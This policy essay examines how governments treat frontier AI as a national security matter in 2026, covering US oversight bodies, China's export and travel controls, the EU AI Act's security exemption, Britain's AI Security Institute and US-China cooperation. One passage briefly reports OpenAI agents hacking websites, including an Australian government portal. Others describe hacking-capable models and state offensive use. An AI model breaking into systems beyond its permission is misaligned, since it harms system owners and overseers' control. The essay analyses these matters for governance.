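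Restricting dangerous abilities can create this kind of sole access. When a government keeps a hacking model from the public, some officials can use it but their political opponents can't. The danger is much smaller if dozens of organisations have the model, as with Mythos, than if one agency does. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems, along with audits for hidden loyalties and models that refuse to help with a coup. Refusing to help with a coup need not conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", since a coup is illegal. The difficult cases would come before an outright coup, when a president claims an emergency power and no court has yet ruled on it.

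This is a forecast, and no public evidence shows that anyone has attempted such a coup. The closest recent evidence concerns a much milder abuse. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the sanctions on Anthropic were "clear retaliation" and a warning to other companies. Judge Lin reached much the same conclusion, though the Pentagon won the parallel case. EFF also treats the June export order as part of the same campaign, which is harder to establish because officials were responding to a reported jailbreak.

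Leaving the models with private companies doesn't remove the danger. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Control Plane*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined Microsoft's chief executive ordering engineers to find flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied, "They'd be shut down." That answer holds as long as someone outside the company is strong enough to shut it down. A government that controls the best models also needs independent institutions that can stop it, such as courts, a legislature or armed forces that would refuse an illegal order.

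### The Super Intelligence Force

American AI policy moved closer to the intelligence agencies on 4 October 2026, when President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As DiMolfetta notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for an intelligence chief.

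Clayton's three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Hegseth and Vice President Vance as members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

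The White House did not release the charter when it announced the group, but journalists obtained a copy. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays Politico's account, describes a very broad remit covering finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. The group must report on AI risks, with attention to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. It will also review how laboratories tell the government about break-ins and jailbreaks, and may recommend making these reports mandatory or automating them, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*.

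The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, though Wiles can extend its life or hand its work to another agency. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael, who called Anthropic a security risk, will build the system through which laboratories report incidents, so Anthropic would have to report its mistakes to him.

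Critics mostly object that the group has no basis in legislation. Hindustan Times reports that Representative Lori Trahan wanted a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether the group would produce real protections or only publicity. Both are Democrats, but UA.News reports that several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plan before Trump announced it. The group also has supporters. Gold, in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026), found mostly positive views of Clayton in Washington and described the task force as concentrating on using existing law.

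Intelligence agencies have gained influence over AI policy without taking it over. Most of the named leaders come from outside those agencies, and Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and cites its methods and the Federal Reserve's as examples of how to manage AI risk. But the NSA already decides which models the June executive order covers, and the head of the intelligence community now also leads the wider debate. If an intelligence agency and a civilian one disagree about releasing a model, the chair of the task force is responsible for one side.

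So far the group has relied on the companies' voluntary accord. On 3 December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by 31 January. These steps are useful, but each company will hire its own auditor, and no legislature has set the standard.

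### Checks on secret decisions

Leicht wants to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies. This works only if the civilian agency can test models itself instead of taking the NSA's word for what they can do, and CAISI doesn't yet have the staff for this. Two agencies with access to the same model might also expose each other's misuse. But both would answer to the president, so this arrangement offers little protection against a president who misuses the model.

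Expiry dates would help because, as Leicht noticed, the government partly reverses its hurried interventions in AI but usually keeps some of what it imposed. Renewal can become a formality, though. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. It would therefore be better if renewing a long-lasting restriction on AI required a vote in Congress.

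The government could publish which abilities bring a model under review and keep the test questions secret. Outsiders could then see whether officials treat companies equally. Foreign governments would learn very little from a list that includes hacking and pathogens.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the details that the public can't see. After the Snowden leak, Congress told the surveillance court to appoint cleared outside lawyers in important cases, so that judges could hear from someone other than the government. Reviewers of AI would need access to the agency's files and to the model, and time to test the model. They would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum. Congress sometimes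 prefers insiders. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* lists the members of a Pentagon committee on AI's future, and the first twelve places all go to defence officials and senior officers.

Judicial review depends on an order to challenge and someone willing to sue. A company that delays a model after a phone call from an official has no written order and little reason to sue. Congress could require officials to put every request to delay or withdraw a model in writing, even if the document stays classified, and let the company challenge the request in court. Courts would probably still defer to the government on how dangerous the model is, but they could at least check whether officials had the legal power to act and had followed their own criteria.

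Reports to Congress matter most when the company doesn't object. Deeks has suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. The public could receive less detailed reports. Clayton's office already publishes yearly figures on the use of the main surveillance laws, and could add the number of AI models the NSA has examined, delayed or rejected. These figures would help settle whether VandeHei was right about the rejected models, and would give attackers almost no useful information.

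## How do China, the EU and the UK draw the line?

American officials have mostly decided case by case which parts of AI need security controls, while China, the European Union and the United Kingdom each started from a more general approach. China's leaders see security at stake in almost every field, then relax control over what they want to spread. EU law treats nearly all AI as a civilian product but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain has no general AI law, and its science and technology ministry houses a testing body that focuses on security threats.

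### China's broad idea of security

Xi Jinping announced the "holistic" concept of national security in April 2014. It covered eleven fields, including political, economic, cultural, technological and information security. Officials have since added others, including data and AI. China's 2015 National Security Law defines security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its territory, the people's welfare, sustainable development and other major interests. Almost any important technology could affect at least one of these interests.

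China's main concern with chatbots is political security. Rules in force since August 2023 ban services from generating content that incites subversion or separatism, and developers whose products could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard sets the tests. At least 90% of the answers to a bank of 2,000 or more questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything remotely political. The 2023 rules don't cover research or companies' internal use of AI that isn't offered to the public in China.

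The Chinese government also wants AI in daily use almost everywhere. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Planners call their approach "coordinating development and security", which they have found hardest to do at the border.

### What may leave China

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for more than $2 billion. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. Its AI agent did office work such as researching a market or preparing a budget, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred the co-founders from leaving the country, and in April the state planning commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls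 this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company under review rules dating from 2021. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks officials gave more weight to the company's Chinese technology, staff and data than to its Singapore headquarters, and did not want to strengthen an American competitor. If this informed guess is right, officials blocked the sale because Manus was valuable rather than because they thought its product was dangerous.

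The government has also restricted travel by AI researchers. In 2025 it reportedly advised leading researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state firms, but rarely on private employees. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

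New border regulations that took effect the same month let officials stop a citizen from leaving for breaking technology export rules, if the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the regulations set no length for such a ban. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) objects that officials need not notify the person if disclosure might affect national security. China's internet regulator replied that the measures target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). That reply does little to reassure an engineer who can't tell which conversations with a foreign colleague count as illegal exports. The limits may also backfire by giving ambitious researchers a reason to emigrate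 before they become important enough to need permission.

### Export controls and open weights

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register such exports since the day it was published. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such interim requirement in earlier revisions of the list.

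Some of the 23, such as malware generators, are plainly dangerous. Others reflect the wider idea of security. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists translation systems for languages spoken in China among the technologies that would need a licence. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", even if the data itself never left the country. Core data is data whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or social order.

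A frontier model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. A model can meet any of these tests without having a dangerous ability. ChinaTalk reported in October that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but four had passed the size threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion weights, so more will pass it. If the ministries adopt the draft, nearly all of China's frontier models will come under security control, but only for export.

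That control would be stricter for some ways of sending a model abroad than for others. The table covers models that need a licence and is based on the commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| By querying it over the internet | Not a technology export |
| From servers abroad that the Chinese company owns | Automatic licence possible |
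| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence possible |
| By installing it on the user's own servers | Ordinary licence |
| From weights or papers that are already public | Not covered |

Chinese officials therefore do not treat a customer's use of a hosted model as an export, whereas Howard Lutnick did in his June order on Fable. Their treatment of open weights is stranger, because a company could publish its weights to everyone, including foreign armies, more easily than it could give them to one foreign bank. This makes little sense as a defence against misuse, but it makes more sense if the government wants to control private deals while keeping open release, which has won Chinese models users around the world.

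The government has considered stricter rules. In the summer, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In May, a meeting of legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them inside China. So far the October draft has not stopped open release. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release their models openly. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Colville wonders whether the new system will mostly add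 paperwork or become a new way to control open models. It could start as paperwork and become a form of control, because officials who receive an application for every large release can later stop approving them automatically.

### How far does Beijing direct its laboratories?

Scholars disagree about how much the Chinese state controls its AI companies. The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai use the term "party-state capitalism" for a system in which the Communist Party puts its own security ahead of growth and influences private firms through party cells and small shareholdings. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues instead that China's AI rules look strict but are lenient in practice, because officials want the industry to grow.

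The Cairo Review takes a position between these, which it calls "state steering". It argues that the government can already influence a laboratory through data rules, public contracts and access to computing power, so it has little need to own one and risk driving away the researchers. The article finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's arms industry. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but gave no public proof, and soldiers can use an open-weight model without its developer's help.

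Recent events suggest that the Chinese state can overrule a company when it cares enough, as it did with Manus. They are much weaker evidence that officials choose what laboratories research. In September the internet regulator was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. Officials would probably not need to investigate this if they ran the companies themselves.

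### The European exemption

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army, a spy agency or a private contractor. The Act's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, explains how the Act treats dual-use systems.

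Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on the purpose of each use, so the same software can be exempt in one use and covered in another. Suppose a company makes software that recognises faces in video. If it sells the software only to an intelligence agency, the Act doesn't apply. If the police later use the software to look for burglars, the Act applies and the police must make sure the software complies. If the company offers it to both from the start, the company itself must comply, though the agency's own use remains exempt. An agency that buys an ordinary commercial version and uses it for spying is also exempt.

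Critics think this exempts the uses that could do the most harm. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, has warned that governments could use the national security label to avoid the Act's safeguards. For example, the Act bans building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet, but an intelligence agency could claim the exemption and build one anyway. Supporters reply that under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had no power to regulate it. The treaty only partly explains the exemption, because the Commission's original 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and national governments added national security during the negotiations.

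The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. The case, *Privacy International*, decided in October 2020, concerned British law that let ministers order telephone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data on their customers' communications. EU privacy law applied because the government had imposed duties on private companies. If the agencies had collected the data without involving the companies, mainly national law would have governed the collection.

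By the same reasoning, a European government that ordered AI companies to hand over their users' conversations would probably have to respect EU privacy law, while an agency that trained its own model on its own data might not. The ruling does less to limit the AI Act's exemption, which expressly covers private contractors. But a court could still examine whether a system was used exclusively for national security, and one that also helped with ordinary policing would fail that test.

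The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, put a similar exemption in its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities "related to" protecting their national security, a looser test than the EU's "exclusively", but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. That condition adds few new duties, but intelligence agencies in member states must already obey the European Convention on Human Rights, and people can take complaints against them to the court in Strasbourg.

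Alongside the exemption, the EU has civilian rules for dangerous AI. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. The official code of practice for these duties covers biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. American officials have given much of this work to the NSA, but in Europe the Commission's AI Office, a civilian regulator, is responsible for it. The office can't see most of the intelligence that national agencies hold, which makes it harder for the office to judge how much a model would help a foreign state.

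### Britain's security institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, but the government said in the same announcement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would still study whether AI could help people with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government also added a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

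The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was alarmed that the government had explicitly dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's work. The omission is defensible, since a biased hiring tool is rarely a threat to the state and existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner can act on it. But those regulators don't have comparable access to unreleased models or comparable technical staff.

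The institute's work has remained broader than its new name suggests. In 2025 it helped run experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people, started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control, and surveyed how many people turn to AI for emotional support. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. It has since tracked how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking.

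One advantage of keeping the tester in a civilian department is that it can publish such results. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the codebreaking agency GCHQ, but does not itself break into foreign systems. Its main weakness is that it depends on companies to share their models and cannot block a release.

Britain also singles out particular uses of AI when it screens takeovers. Under 2021 regulations, anyone buying more than 25% of a company must first notify the government if the company develops AI for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The notification rule would probably not cover an agent for office work, such as Manus, but ministers can still examine any deal that might endanger national security.

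### One hacking model in three systems

A new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would be treated quite differently in each place. In China, its developer would probably need a licence to give the weights to a foreign customer, and the public version would also have to pass tests on political content unrelated to hacking. In Britain, the institute could test the model, publish its findings and warn the people who defend important networks, but the company would decide whether to release it.

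The EU has the strongest power to deal with the model openly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine those that refuse. American officials had no clear power to do this when they acted against Fable in June. The EU's power comes from product regulation, so the Commission must give reasons, which the company can challenge in court. But if a European intelligence agency used the model to break into foreign networks, neither the Commission nor the AI Act could stop it.

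## Can states cooperate on AI they treat as a security matter?

In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate American attack, but China might well have suspected one if the agents had broken into its power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that Washington or Beijing could easily reassure the other after such an incident, and thinks a hotline would help. Even close rivals therefore have something to gain from talking about AI, but a state that treats AI as a security matter keeps secret much of what its rival would need to know.

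### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. A state that fears attack arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms too. The first state sees its fears confirmed and arms further. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look the same.

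Preparing to attack and preparing to defend look very similar when they involve a hacking model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public so that defenders could repair their software first. By early June, according to The Cairo Review, there were reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese networks. A Chinese official who knew of both could reasonably conclude that withholding the model for safety had given the United States a weapon.

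An article in the Cairo Review argues that Anthropic makes this worse by saying both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more reason China has to see American laboratories as part of a security project and their safety standards as a way to exclude China. Both governments then pull their laboratories closer. The article is describing how Beijing would probably reason, and doesn't show that Chinese officials have dismissed a particular warning for this reason. But China has responded to controls with some of its own. On 4 December 2026 its foreign ministry complained of a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), while China's proposed curbs on exporting AI were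 still pending.

Whether rivals can escape the dilemma depends on what they think they would gain by racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one government. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Here both governments do best if both hold back. But a government that holds back alone gets the worst result, so it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Inspections can provide that confidence. If the government instead expects racing alone to bring a permanent lead, worth 5 rather than 3, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Inspections then help only if they would reveal cheating early enough for the rival to catch up or retaliate. A belief in decisive advantage therefore makes agreement much harder, even if the belief is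 wrong.

### Would a longer lead help?

Many Americans think the United States can negotiate better if it is ahead in AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the lead over China gives the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage risks. A two-month pause, for example, would erase a one-month lead but not a one-year lead. Fist and colleagues also want the government to invest in verification technology and prepare for diplomacy, so they don't treat the lead as a substitute for an agreement.

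The leverage from chip restrictions is less certain. Anews mentions reports that the latest American restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, which suggests that China would make some concessions to have them lifted. However, Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The better these chips become, the less the United States has to offer. And if the United States would never sell its chips to China, withholding them slows China down but gives it no reason to make concessions.

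China also has to believe that it is behind. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP almost the opposite, that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. Two governments can start talks while each thinks it is ahead, but they will struggle to agree on what a lead is worth if one of them doesn't recognise it.

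### What nuclear rivals managed to share

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their bomb designs secret throughout the Cold War and still cooperated on nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the Americans shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

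The two countries also learned to check each other's claims. A treaty they had signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about whether they could measure the explosions accurately enough from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened, without learning how the bomb worked. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

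Checking a warhead is harder, because almost any detailed measurement reveals something about its design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way around this. To check whether a warhead due for destruction matches a genuine one taken from a missile, inspectors would send neutrons through it and count how many reach each detector on the other side. The raw counts would form a picture of the design, so the owner would secretly load each detector beforehand with a number that cancels the picture out. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach a detector, the owner starts that detector at 700. When the warhead is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the inspectors see a blank image, whereas a fake would leave marks on the image.

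The owner could cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit the fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set to use on each object, so they have an even chance of catching the trick each time. After five rounds, a cheat has about a 3% chance of going undetected. Researchers at Princeton later tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty uses it yet.

This method is based on the zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, so something similar ought to be possible for AI. A company might one day prove that a model had passed a particular test without revealing its weights. But software also creates problems that warheads don't. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas a laboratory can copy a model's weights to an undeclared machine. A model can also gain new abilities from a week of further training after the inspectors leave. And some AI safety methods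 make models more capable, while a lock on a bomb doesn't make it more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

States still have a selfish reason to help a rival. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Americans would be safer if criminals couldn't steal a hacking model from a Chinese laboratory. But better security there would also keep out American spies, so the NSA might not want the US government to share its best advice.

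### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas of technical work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared tools and computers for research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do. They considered four risks in each area.

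| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possible, about chips and data centres | Possible, through hidden flaws |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Less likely, as everyone has access | Sometimes | Yes, including misuse of shared computers |
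| Evaluations | Mostly indirectly | Yes, for some test methods | Yes, in fields such as hacking | Possible in joint tests |

Protocols and verification are well suited to cooperation because protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, and verification usually confirms an existing claim rather than uncovering something new. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

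Cooperating on evaluations is riskier because good testers try to get a model to perform as well as possible. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and a rival that learned such a trick could use it to improve its own models. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Infrastructure is useful for almost any AI work, so a state could use a cluster of chips shared for safety work to train models instead.

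These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they didn't try to compare the benefits, so the area rated safest could achieve very little. Verification also looks safer to research than to use. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a government that helped design the checking software could hide a flaw in it that let its own violations pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws. That seems sensible, though intelligence agencies might pay more for a flaw than the project could.

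Cooperation is already common among individual scientists. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American work on AI safety. However, most American AI safety papers have no foreign authors.

### Four proposals

People have proposed several kinds of agreement, which differ a good deal in what they would require states to reveal.

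| Proposal | What states would share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Training plans, security measures, data centre use, test results | The leading states would have to admit inspectors themselves |
| Treaty on the spread of chips | A register of advanced chips and who holds them | China increasingly makes its own |
| Allied recognition of tests | Test methods and results | Security agencies classify some of them |
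| Pacing automated AI research | How much research AI does, and how much computing power it uses | Governments barely know this about their own companies |

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested something like it for AI, possibly including China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes such an agency in detail. Governments would first require their own companies to report training runs, security measures, large data centres and safety tests, and the agency would then monitor how well each government enforced its rules. Auditors could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip answered too slowly, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip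 was in use but not what it was computing.

That protects secrets well, but a chip serving customers looks just like one running automated AI research, which may be what the other side most wants to know about. The nuclear comparison also makes the proposal look a little better than it is. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making them, and the United States and China let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would have to start with those two countries, so in that respect it would be closer to the treaties under which the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missiles.

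Belfield would back up the inspectorate with a treaty on chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that didn't regulate frontier AI to the agency's standards couldn't import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and auditors would check at random that chips were at their registered locations. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the nuclear export lists each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Access to chips was a strong incentive to join when Belfield wrote this in 2024, but it is weaker for China now, for the same reason that American leverage is. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better methods let developers build frontier models with far less computing power.

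Allies could start smaller by accepting each other's tests. The European Union and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories, so they don't both have to inspect the same factory. In AI, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Each partner would have to share its methods and results in enough detail for the others to trust them. A civilian regulator such as the EU's AI Office could hardly accept a result from the NSA's classified benchmark if it weren't allowed to see the questions.

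*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, addresses the hardest part of cooperation. It mostly asks for tools that would make it possible to agree later to slow automated AI research. Fist and colleagues reply that they aren't sure the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. If pacing became necessary, they would first set thresholds for when automated research is dangerous. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI.

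To make that work between rivals, each would have to tell the other how much of its laboratories' research was done by AI. The US government could not do this reliably today, because companies don't have to disclose most of that information to anyone. Fist and colleagues mention a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require confidential reports on the risks of using models internally. Even people who care mainly about an international agreement may therefore need a domestic reporting law first.

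### What allies learned in 2026

The June order on Anthropic's models made no distinction between allied users, such as a British hospital, and Chinese spies. Allies learned that friendly relations with Washington did not guarantee access to American models, and that they could lose it without warning. According to Maldonado and The Cairo Review, this makes Chinese open models more attractive. An ally that doesn't want to rely on Chinese models or risk losing American ones would need a capable model of its own or a legally binding American promise of access.

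By contrast, British officials heard of the cryptography findings through classified channels, in time to reassure the public the day after the American warning. This suggests that allies can share sensitive news about AI quickly through old intelligence partnerships. But those partnerships don't include everyone who needs to fix their systems. Banks in Brazil, Indonesia and China may well use the same encryption as banks in London, but warning Beijing would also have helped China protect messages that the NSA might want to read.

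American alliances on AI otherwise focus on supply chains. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration by the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. ("SI" means "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.) China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". The declaration doesn't settle what happened in June, because it aims to keep technology from rivals, not to guarantee it to partners. In the same month, the new American chip rule made most buyers in Singapore depend on licences.

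### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led its first round in September. When Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI".

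By mid-November the channel was still not operational, and communication relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions the agreement. Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

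The military understanding is therefore worth less for now than the 2024 nuclear statement, which was at least written down. The understanding also leaves out the most likely failure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still approve each strike, so both governments could say they were keeping to the agreement.

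The dialogue is also unusual because it is part of the trade negotiations. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams already had a frequent and fairly stable channel, and were likely to steer the talks towards subjects such as export controls. Using that channel got the talks started, but it ties them to other disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings would also make it harder for either side to cancel a safety talk to punish the other over tariffs.

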